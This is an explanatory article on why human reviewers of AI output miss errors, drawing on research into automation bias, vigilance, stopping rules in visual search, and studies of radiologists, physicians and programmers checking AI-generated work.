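# How human reviewers of AI output stop checking too early: attention, time pressure and automation bias

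## What does a person who approves AI output have to do, and how can the check fail?

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces before it has consequences. A radiologist signs a report that a language model drafted, a programmer accepts or refuses a change that a coding assistant wrote, and a bank employee decides whether to release a payment that a fraud model has held back. Organisations use reviewers because AI systems make mistakes that nobody foresaw in testing, and in some fields because the law requires it. Review protects people only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. Research on people who monitor machines dates back to the mid-twentieth century, and it gives several reasons to doubt that reviewers will reliably notice them.

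The reviewer must approve, correct or reject what the AI produced, or clear or escalate something it flagged. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight more broadly, as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Their definition also covers developers who watch for a slow decline in a model's accuracy and compliance officers who enforce contracts. The reviewer does what they call real-time oversight, checking single outputs before harm occurs. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats this as the point where a person can make the most difference, because the output has not yet taken effect.

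A reviewer must have some idea of what a correct output would look like, compare the actual output with it, and be willing to act on a difference. The check can fail at that last step even when the reviewer saw the problem. The EDPS describes operators who don't override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. It also holds that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, regardless of who signed it. Its example is a tool that the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. This suggests that officers may have deferred to the tool, but a careful officer would also agree with a good tool most of the time, so a high rate of agreement alone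 doesn't show that nobody was checking.

### Approving an output and clearing a flag

Much review consists of approving AI output before it takes effect, for example before a report goes into a patient's file, a code change goes into a product, or an AI agent carries out its next step. (An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, often asking its user for permission along the way.) The dangerous error in this kind of review is approving output that should have been stopped. The output looks finished, and the reviewer's default is to let it pass.

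How much work an approval takes depends on the output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that to approve an agent's action responsibly, a user would have to judge the step as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended effects, follow the agent's plan, and remember what it has already done. The stakes can be high, since agents have deleted files and made private data public. The user is usually also waiting for the agent to finish the task while checking its work.

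In other jobs the AI flags items in a stream and the reviewer decides what to do with them. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that analyses head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score; radiologists or emergency clinicians then review the flags. Transaction monitoring and computer security work similarly, with an analyst closing each alert or passing it on. The dangerous error here is often dismissing a correct flag, because the reviewer decides that the shadow on the scan is harmless or that the odd login was an employee on holiday. Escalating a false flag also does harm (an unnecessary treatment, a customer whose card stops working), but someone later in the process usually has a chance to correct the mistake.

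A reviewer makes a *wrong approval* by releasing a bad item they reviewed, either by letting a defective output through or by dismissing a correct flag. Trust in the tool has opposite effects on this error in the two jobs. A reviewer who defers to a drafting tool approves its bad drafts. With a flagging tool, deference leads the reviewer to escalate false flags, and they are more likely to dismiss a correct flag after losing faith in the tool. Flagging tools can also miss bad items. A radiologist still looks at the whole scan and may find what the tool missed, but a fraud analyst may never see the payments that the model let pass.

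### Four outcomes and two hundred items

Suppose a fairly good reviewer handles 200 items in a shift, 4 of them defective. A defective item is a bad draft if the job is approving drafts, or an alert that points to real trouble if the job is clearing alerts. Each item ends in one of four ways, and the table gives the counts for this imaginary reviewer.

| | Reviewer stops the item (rejects, corrects or escalates it) | Reviewer lets the item through (approves it or dismisses the flag) |
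|---|---|---|
| Defective output, or correct flag (4) | Catch: 3 | Wrong approval: 1 |
| Sound output, or false flag (196) | False rejection: 10 | Correct approval: 186 |

The *catch rate* is the share of defective items that the reviewer stops, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer stops, here 10 of 196, or about 5%. The reviewer decides 189 of the 200 items correctly, or 94.5%. A colleague who approved everything unread would get 196 right, or 98%, so the share of correct decisions is close to useless as a measure of checking when defects are this rare.

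Psychologists analyse such tables with signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no judgments on imperfect evidence. It calls the four cells hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection. Confusingly, a reviewer who rightly approves an item has made a "correct rejection", because the signal being rejected is a defect. The theory separates two things that an overall score combines. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a person tells defective items from sound ones. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence the person wants before calling an item defective. Researchers calculate both from the catch rate and the false rejection rate. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying the framework to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

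The article on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives an example of two people with identical sensitivity. One detects 84% of the signals and raises false alarms on 16% of the other items. The second says yes on weaker evidence, and so detects 98% of the signals but raises false alarms on half of the other items. The table below applies those rates to the 200 items and adds a third reviewer with the same sensitivity, who leans equally far the other way from the second and objects only on unusually strong evidence.

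| Evidence wanted before rejecting | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Defects caught per shift (of 4) | Sound items stopped per shift (of 196) | Share of all decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 98% | 50% | 3.9 | 98 | 51% |
| Moderate | 84% | 16% | 3.4 | 31 | 84% |
| Much | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 4 to 5 | 97% |

The reviewer who misses half the defects looks best of the three in the last column, and is probably also the most popular, because hardly anyone has good work sent back. The figures assume that the evidence follows a bell curve and varies equally for sound and defective items, which may not be true of real queues. Still, they show that a reviewer who is able to see the defects can have a low catch rate after becoming reluctant to act unless certain. A low catch rate can also come from lower sensitivity, as when a reviewer skims and never gathers enough evidence to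 tell a good item from a bad one, and that problem needs a different remedy.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers ran into these difficulties long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operators an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is monitoring the control system, so operators have to check the work of a system that was installed because it does the job better than they do.

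Bainbridge argued that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The operator's skill also fades from lack of use, yet the abnormal situations that call for intervention need more skill than usual.

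Attention was the other weak point. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Plant managers traditionally dealt with this by making operators keep a log, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone approving AI output can likewise tick a box marked "I have reviewed this output" without taking in what it says.

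Only some of this applies to reviewing AI output. A draft report can, in principle, wait until the reviewer has finished, whereas a plant keeps running while the operator thinks. The reviewer also has something to examine in every item, even if defects are rare. The problem of judging a system that outperforms its judge applies fully, and it has become harder as outputs have grown longer and more expert. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument about fading skill to AI agents. They argue that the more work an agent takes on, the less its user practises the skills needed to supervise it, though they call the evidence for this "emerging".

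### Names for different failures

Writers on the subject use a handful of terms for what goes wrong, sometimes loosely.

*Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It takes two forms. A person commits an error of commission by following wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the dose the software suggests despite evidence against it in the patient's chart. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a proofreader overlooks a misspelt name that the spellchecker did not underline.

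*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. For example, an editor might open every citation during the first month with a drafting tool and later open only one in thirty, though the tool still invents sources just as often. But a person who seldom checks may be using their time sensibly if the system almost never fails and the stakes are low.

The *vigilance decrement* means that people become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task. For example, a security analyst recognises a forged login in the first twenty minutes of a shift but misses an identical one two hours later.

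The term *premature closure* comes from research on medical diagnosis. Graber and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, describe it as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. For example, a physician reads "pneumonia" in the AI's summary, sees that the cough fits, and doesn't consider the blood test that suggests a clot in the lung. Some researchers classify premature closure as a cognitive bias. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, argue that it is instead a consequence of misleading information, which makes people confident in a wrong answer early, so they stop searching.

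*Need for closure* is the wish for any definite answer over uncertainty. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, treat it as both a lasting trait, stronger in some people than in others, and a state that a situation can bring on. A claims officer who hates to leave a file open overnight decides it at five o'clock on the information she has, and either a refusal or an approval would satisfy the wish.

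These terms describe different things, so they aren't competing explanations. Automation bias depends on the source of an answer, and it could not occur if the same words did not come from a machine. The vigilance decrement depends on time spent on a task, and it would also affect someone inspecting bottles. Premature closure means that a search ended too early, whether or not a computer was involved. Need for closure is one of several motives that might end a search early. Complacency concerns how a person divides effort between checking the machine and doing other tasks.

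Automation bias and complacency are nevertheless hard to distinguish in practice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both, which researchers had typically treated as separate topics. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Others had seen automation bias as a special case of decision bias, but the review found that it depends on similar processes of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both, and that the person, the situation and the machine all contribute. A reviewer who accepts a wrong draft may have looked at the contrary evidence and discounted it, or may never have looked at it.

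Their review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not eliminate complacency, and neither training, instructions nor working in a team prevented automation bias. The studies it reviewed predate today's AI systems, so they don't prove that people reviewing a chatbot's draft will have the same problems, but they give strong reason to presume it.

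### What one wrong approval can reveal

Suppose one of the 4 defective items is an AI-drafted radiology report that places a fracture in the left wrist, but the image shows the right wrist. The reviewer, three hours into her shift, signs the report. She may have noticed the mismatch and trusted the draft over her own eyes, or she may have stopped opening the images for simple fractures weeks ago. She may have been tired, or confirmed that there was a fracture and looked no further, or badly wanted one thing off her list. In every case, the log shows the same approval and the time she gave it.

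More than one of these can be true at once. Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors and found 7 that nobody could fairly be blamed for. In the other 93, they identified 548 contributing factors, an average of 5.9 per case. Faults in the system, such as poor procedures and communication, contributed to 65% of the errors and faults in thinking contributed to 74%, so many cases had both.

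Even that tally may be unreliable, because its compilers knew that each case had gone wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight case histories and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases were present. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong, and they disagreed about which biases were present. An investigator who asks why a reviewer approved a faulty item already knows that it was faulty, and may overestimate the reviewer's bias for the same reason.

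Timing data are of limited help in telling these explanations apart. Al Essa and colleagues recorded how long medical students spent reading each part of a case, and they caution that shorter reading does not by itself identify premature closure. A student who reads on only to confirm a first guess may also read faster. A comparison over many items, changing one condition at a time, can separate the explanations. If the catch rate drops only when the AI's answer is in view, automation bias is the more likely cause. A drop in the third hour, with or without an AI, points more to the length of the shift.

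## How does a reviewer decide when to stop looking?

A reviewer who finds a defect can stop there and send the item back. A sound item has no defect to find, so at some point she has to decide that she has looked long enough. Whatever condition she stops on is her *stopping rule*, even if she couldn't put it into words. She may stop at the last page, when the tests pass, or when nothing has bothered her for a while. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, an article on visual search, describes the decision as a trade-off between the time saved by not looking everywhere and the risk of missing something.

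### Time against risk

A small model makes the trade exact. Suppose that an AI-drafted document is defective with probability p, and that a reviewer who checks a defective one finds the defect at a rate of λ (lambda) per minute. At λ = 0.5 she needs two minutes on average. The chance that she has still not found it after t minutes is e^(−λt), which shrinks by about 39% a minute, so each clean minute is mild evidence that the document is sound. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is defective after t clean minutes is:

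q(t) = p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

Let L be the loss from releasing a defective document and k the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time. Another minute of checking has an expected gain of roughly λ × q(t) × L, so she should continue as long as that gain exceeds k.

With p = 2%, λ = 0.5, L = $1,000 and k = $1, further checking costs more than it saves once q(t) falls to 0.2%, which happens after about 4.6 minutes. A reviewer who stops then misses about 10% of the defects. If a run of good drafts has convinced her that only 0.5% are defective, when the real figure is still 2%, she follows the same rule but stops after about 1.8 minutes and misses about 40% of the defects.

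| Real share of defective documents | Share the reviewer believes | She stops after | Defects she misses | Defective documents released per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.5 min | 4% | 2 |
| 2% | 2% | 4.6 min | 10% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8 min | 40% | 2 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.8 min | 40% | 8 |
| 2% | 0.2% or less | 0 min | 100% | 20 |

When the reviewer's belief about the AI's error rate is correct, about 2 defective documents per thousand get past her whether the AI is mediocre or excellent. A better AI only shortens her checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which builds on the search theory Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the Second World War, makes the same prediction for well-calibrated workers. It also predicts that checking time falls linearly with the logarithm of the AI's error rate, so each halving of the error rate shortens the check by the same amount,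 about 1.4 minutes in the example.

Trusting the AI too much costs more than trusting it too little. In *Counting the Bandages*, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m incurs an extra loss proportional to m − 1 − ln m. With the figures above, a reviewer who thinks defects are four times rarer than they are loses about $3.25 per document. One who thinks they are four times more common loses about $1.35, mostly from time spent on unnecessary checking.

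A reviewer who underestimates the defect rate can discover her mistake only if she keeps checking. If she believes that 0.5% of documents contain a defect, she still catches 60% of the defects, so she finds one in 1.2% of documents. That is more than twice what she expected and a good reason to slow down. A reviewer who believes the rate is 0.2% or less never opens a document, so she finds no defects and has no reason to change her mind.

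The model's weakest assumption is that the detection rate stays constant. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes instead that the first checks catch conspicuous errors and that deeper checks, such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert, take increasing effort. Suppose the reviewer finds half of the defects at a rate of 1 per minute and the other half at only 0.1 per minute. With the other figures unchanged, a reviewer following the rule would stop after about three and a half minutes, having missed 3% of the conspicuous defects and 70% of the subtle ones.

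When a reviewer stops also depends on whose loss she counts. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs, because the worker bears the effort of checking and the institution bears much of the damage. If the reviewer in the example would bear only $100 of the $1,000 loss, she would have no reason to start reading, though her employer would want her to read for the full 4.6 minutes.

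With an AI agent, the user also has to decide how often to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) modelled this for online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Estimated total completion time was lowest with a moderate number of confirmations. With few confirmations, users lost time undoing work built on an early mistake, and with a confirmation at nearly every step, they lost time confirming. A schedule that placed the same number of confirmations more carefully did slightly better than the best random one. However, the model measures only time, so it doesn't account for harm that can't be undone, such as an agent sending a private file to a stranger.

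### Quitting thresholds and rare targets

Psychologists have mostly studied stopping in visual search, where a person looks for, say, a letter T among many Ls and presses one key for "present" and another for "absent". Their models include a *quitting threshold*, a limit on the search. A person who reaches it before finding a target answers "absent".

People normally tune this threshold by learning what they missed, but outside the laboratory they often can't. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, studied what people use instead. The experimenters tracked participants' eyes and inserted a target near the point of gaze at a chosen moment, which let them control how long finding it took. The average time to find a target affected how long people searched before answering "absent", but the variability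 of that time did not. A reviewer of AI output also learns little about what she missed. If she estimates how long defects take to find from the ones she has found, she is relying on the easier ones and will tend to stop too soon to find the rest.

Reviewers are more likely to stop too early when the output is long. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* discusses experiments by Dukewich and Klein in which people said whether a target was present among varying numbers of distractors. Search times rose less with display size than they would have if people had stayed as accurate on large displays, probably because people gave up on those displays before finding the target. Someone reviewing a forty-page report may likewise give it more time than a four-page one, but not ten times as much.

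The best-known finding about quitting a search is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found this *prevalence effect* in searches for driving hazards, in baggage X-rays and in medical images. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and US airport screeners show it too, and researchers have had trouble reducing it. Targets are rare in breast screening, which finds only three or four cancers per thousand women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The same article points out that the image stays on the screen until the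 radiologist chooses to move on, so cancers are not missed because the image disappeared too soon.

Part of the effect is optimal under the stopping model. When targets are rare, a long search is seldom worthwhile, and in the first three rows of the table the share of missed defects rises from 4% to 40% even though the reviewer follows the model. But the model overpredicts the increase. With the detection rate and the costs held fixed, its miss rate is proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is prevalence, so it grows 99-fold as prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. The participants' miss rate grew about fourfold. They may have adjusted their searches only partly, or many of their misses at both prevalence levels may have had causes other than stopping.

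Researchers have several explanations for the effect besides early quitting. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* says another likely cause is that people need stronger evidence to report a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says that in some circumstances people may also get so used to pressing "absent" that they press it before they have finished looking. The same could happen to a reviewer who routinely clicks "Approve".

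Some direct evidence suggests that people quit searching earlier when targets are rare. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, people searching still images took 3.94 seconds to answer "absent" when targets were rare and 4.20 seconds when they were more common, a difference of only 6% that was significant only on a one-tailed test. The experimenters also used moving displays, which people watched continuously, responding only when they saw a target. Nobody could quit a trial early, yet the prevalence effect still appeared. The experimenters attributed it to a change in how much evidence people needed before responding.

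*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, June 2026) makes early quitting look even less important. In the experiment, 60 people each searched 1,420 displays. Targets appeared on 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on displays with a target they reported more wandering when targets were rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, prevalence added little to the prediction once the model included mind wandering. The team had expected mind wandering to explain only part of the effect, and concluded that prevalence probably also has some influence of its own.

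Correct "absent" answers were slightly slower when people's minds wandered. A reviewer whose mind wanders may therefore spend longer on an item but take in less of it, and a minimum reading time would not prevent this. The experimenters relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and did not assign it, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

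Whatever the mechanism, people respond to the prevalence they experience, which may differ from the real one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who sort images of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and others. Such workers often get feedback on a separate set of items with known answers. A manager can change the mix in that set to shift what the workers expect, without changing the production queue. The paper also warns that annotators who see similar base rates may make the same mistakes. A second reviewer from the same queue is then a weaker safeguard than an independent one.

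*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the prevalence effect, which fits the idea that at least some misses come from how people choose to direct their effort.

### When a find or a highlight ends the search

A person who finds one target often misses a second in the same image. Radiologists have long called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the first find satisfies the searcher. Psychologists now tend to say "subsequent search misses", which leaves the cause open.

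When a reviewer of AI output stops looking after the first error, the harm depends on what she does next. If she sends the whole draft back and checks the new version from the start, stopping early does little harm. But if she corrects a wrong dose herself and approves the rest, she will miss a wrong patient name two lines down. If anything, a first error should make her search longer, because an AI that misread one part of its source may have misread another.

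A highlight from an AI can end a search in a similar way. In 2024, psychologists tested this online with 163 people, who looked for a T among Ls against a background resembling breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no highlights. The other two groups saw a red circle, like the marks that detection software puts on a mammogram, on every display with a T and on half of those without one. On displays with a T, the circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other, and surrounded an L the rest of the time.

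People with the reliable circle found 78% of the targets overall, against 63% for people without circles. But when the reliable circle marked the wrong spot and the target was elsewhere, they found only 42%. They also gave up sooner when a misleading circle appeared on a display with no target, taking 3.3 seconds to answer "absent", against 4.4 seconds in the group without circles. The unreliable circle had neither effect.

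Stopping sooner was partly a reasonable response to the odds. Based on the proportions used in the experiment, the chance of a target elsewhere was 20% once the reliable circle had turned out to mark an L, 43% once the unreliable circle had, and 33% when there were no circles. Participants' estimates at the end were close, at 23% for the reliable circle and 37% for the unreliable one. People with the reliable circle therefore had less reason to keep searching, and they stopped sooner. They were also faster on displays without a circle, which suggests that they had relaxed their searches in general as well as after a misleading mark. Whether they relaxed too much depends on how serious a miss is, and misses had no consequences for these volunteers.

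Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the highlight on a mammogram with a text message beside it and tested student volunteers who had learned to recognise simulated cancers. Cancers appeared in 10% of the images, and the message was right about two-thirds of the time, but participants still relied on it too heavily. They missed fewer cancers when a definite message ("Cancer Present") appeared only for suspected cancers than when every image had a verdict. A reader who sees "Cancer Absent" has a reason to stop searching, but without a message she must decide for herself when to stop. Researchers have also used eye-tracking to test whether experienced mammographers search less when an AI marks the image.

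### Programmers checking a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched people approve an AI agent's code, a task closer to a reviewer's daily work than experiments with letters on a screen. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom described something like the stopping model. They checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, and after the AI had done well for a while. Some did so deliberately, while others noticed only when something went wrong, as when one found that an AI had cited a nonexistent article.

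In the main study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

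Participants found and repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

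Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what became of that effort:

- In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 40 tasks participants tested a risk that arose from the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
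- They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and repaired it in 26. They resolved two more defects in other ways.

One task shows why generic checks fail. The agent had to add up a gym member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled payments, but its faulty code ignored the refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled payment would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In the stopping model, a generic check has a detection rate near zero for such a defect, so a participant could spend an hour on it and learn nothing. She may still treat that hour as evidence that the code is correct and grow more confident. If many participants did this, it would explain the high ratings after failures.

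Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. The time for resolved tasks includes repairing the defect, or getting the agent to, and testing the result. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report when participants first noticed the defect, so we can't tell how much of the five-minute gap was spent looking, or conclude from it that participants stopped too early on the tasks they didn't resolve.

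A comparison between tasks also counts against the simple reading, because what participants were looking for evidently mattered more than how long they looked. They caught the billing defect 75% of the time, in tasks that took 6.1 minutes on average, including any repairs. In a task about merging overlapping class times, the code wrongly joined classes that ran back to back. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on this task and caught the defect once in 12 attempts.

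Still, repair may not explain all of the time difference. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time in the tasks they resolved, against 43% in those they failed. They may have been reading and thinking during these pauses, but waiting for the agent to rewrite the code looks the same in a keyboard log. Participants also rated their own checking as more thorough in the tasks where they caught the defect, but they gave those ratings afterwards, when they knew they had found something. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to record when participants found the defect, or end the check at set times and ask for a verdict.

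Better-targeted checks seem to explain much of the improvement over the session. After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. The share of tasks with extra checking stayed at about 92%, but more of the checks addressed the requirements, and participants more often recognised what the results meant. They had also had more practice by then, and at least one had begun to suspect a trap.

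An obvious failure seemed to sharpen people's attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One success is weak evidence that an AI has become reliable. A reviewer who has seen one failure in three tasks might estimate the error rate at 33%, and after another success at 25%. Using the figures from the earlier example, that change should shorten her eleven-minute check by less than a minute. If the drop from 50% to 9% is real, people overreact to a single good result. But the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Across all tasks, participants did no better on silent defects after an obvious failure (40%) than before one (39%).

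### When is it sensible to check rarely?

If the best stopping point leaves some defects behind, a missed defect does not prove that the reviewer was careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in 2000 about people who supervise automated machinery. An operator has several things to watch and can look at only one at a time. If one system almost never fails, the best plan is to check it rarely, and an operator who follows that plan perfectly will still miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki concluded that researchers should judge complacency by whether an operator looks less often than an optimal observer would, not by how many failures the operator misses.

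The argument is a good objection to laboratory studies that inferred complacency from missed failures. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared earlier participants' monitoring with it. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time, when growing complacency should have made them worse. The argument also fits the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency appears when manual tasks compete for the operator's attention, since looking away from the automation is more reasonable when there is something else useful to look at.

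The same argument could excuse almost any amount of neglect unless someone checks the numbers. In the third and fourth rows of the earlier table, the reviewer stops after 1.8 minutes and misses 40% of the defects. She is right to stop then if 0.5% of the documents are defective, but if 2% are, she is releasing four times as many defective documents as she thinks. She behaves the same way either way, so studying only her timing or catch rate could not distinguish the two cases. An organisation would need an estimate of the real error rate that doesn't depend on what she catches, for example from a second, much more thorough review of a random sample. Planted errors can help measure how quickly she finds defects.

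A study would also need to test whether a reviewer looks longer when a mistake would do more harm or when the AI gets worse, as an optimal reviewer would. *Counting the Bandages* cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. It also suggests telling people the AI's error rate to see whether they adjust, and predicts that if an experimenter leads workers to trust the AI too much, they will work faster and worse. Reviewers who spent ninety seconds regardless of such changes would be following a habit, even if ninety seconds was the right amount of time when someone measured it.

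One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. A short check may well be optimal for someone with nothing to lose. But a person who knowingly stops early should also know that the code might be wrong, and say so when asked. Most of those who missed a defect said they were confident that the code met every requirement, which low stakes do not explain, even if they can explain why these reviewers stopped when they did.

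## How far does the AI's verdict sway trained reviewers?

When a reviewer approves an AI's mistake, the AI may have swayed her, or she may have missed a problem she would also have missed on her own. Only the first is automation bias. Researchers can tell the two apart by having the same people judge the same items with and without the AI, or by showing everyone the same mistake and telling some people it came from a machine and others that it came from a colleague. Several well-known experiments did neither, so they show that people accept wrong advice, but not how many of those errors the advice caused.

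### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, read them again with marks from a commercial detection tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The tool marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the tool got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

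On the 14 cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (their catch rate, not d′) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their miss rate therefore rose from 29% to 61%. Nearly half of the misses with AI can be explained without automation bias, because the readers missed 29% of these cancers without the tool. The other 32 percentage points are an estimate of what the tool added.

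These were errors of omission. The 14 false marks could have led the readers to make the opposite error, which is to follow the tool and recall a healthy woman for tests. But they recalled healthy women less often with the tool than without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the tool. Only two did after the tool had put three marks on it. The marks had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

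Both changes would also appear if the readers had adopted a stricter criterion in the second round. The tool may have caused that shift, but every reader did the unaided round first, so the second reading itself could have contributed. Starting half of the readers with the AI would have separated the two effects.

Readers inspected the images slightly less with the AI, according to the gaze data. On the cancers that the tool missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one fixation over a 25-second reading. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers concluded that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. One fixation seems too little to explain a fall of 32 points, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool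 had not marked it.

Hall also reports that the researchers acknowledged as limits that they tested one company's software, included few normal cases that the tool had handled correctly, and recruited readers with little experience of working with AI. The tool was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate, which gave attentive readers a reason to distrust it. Readers who work daily with a more reliable tool might defer to it more.

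The AI's marks can also improve a reviewer's search. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a Dutch-led study in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at regions that contained real lesions. The study found no evidence of a difference in average reading time.

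### Physicians with a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

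Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the average score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

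The trial had no group without AI, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Physicians given flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have alone. The result does show that a course on evaluating AI output did not make physicians immune to wrong recommendations, but because every participant had taken the course, the trial could not test whether it helped.

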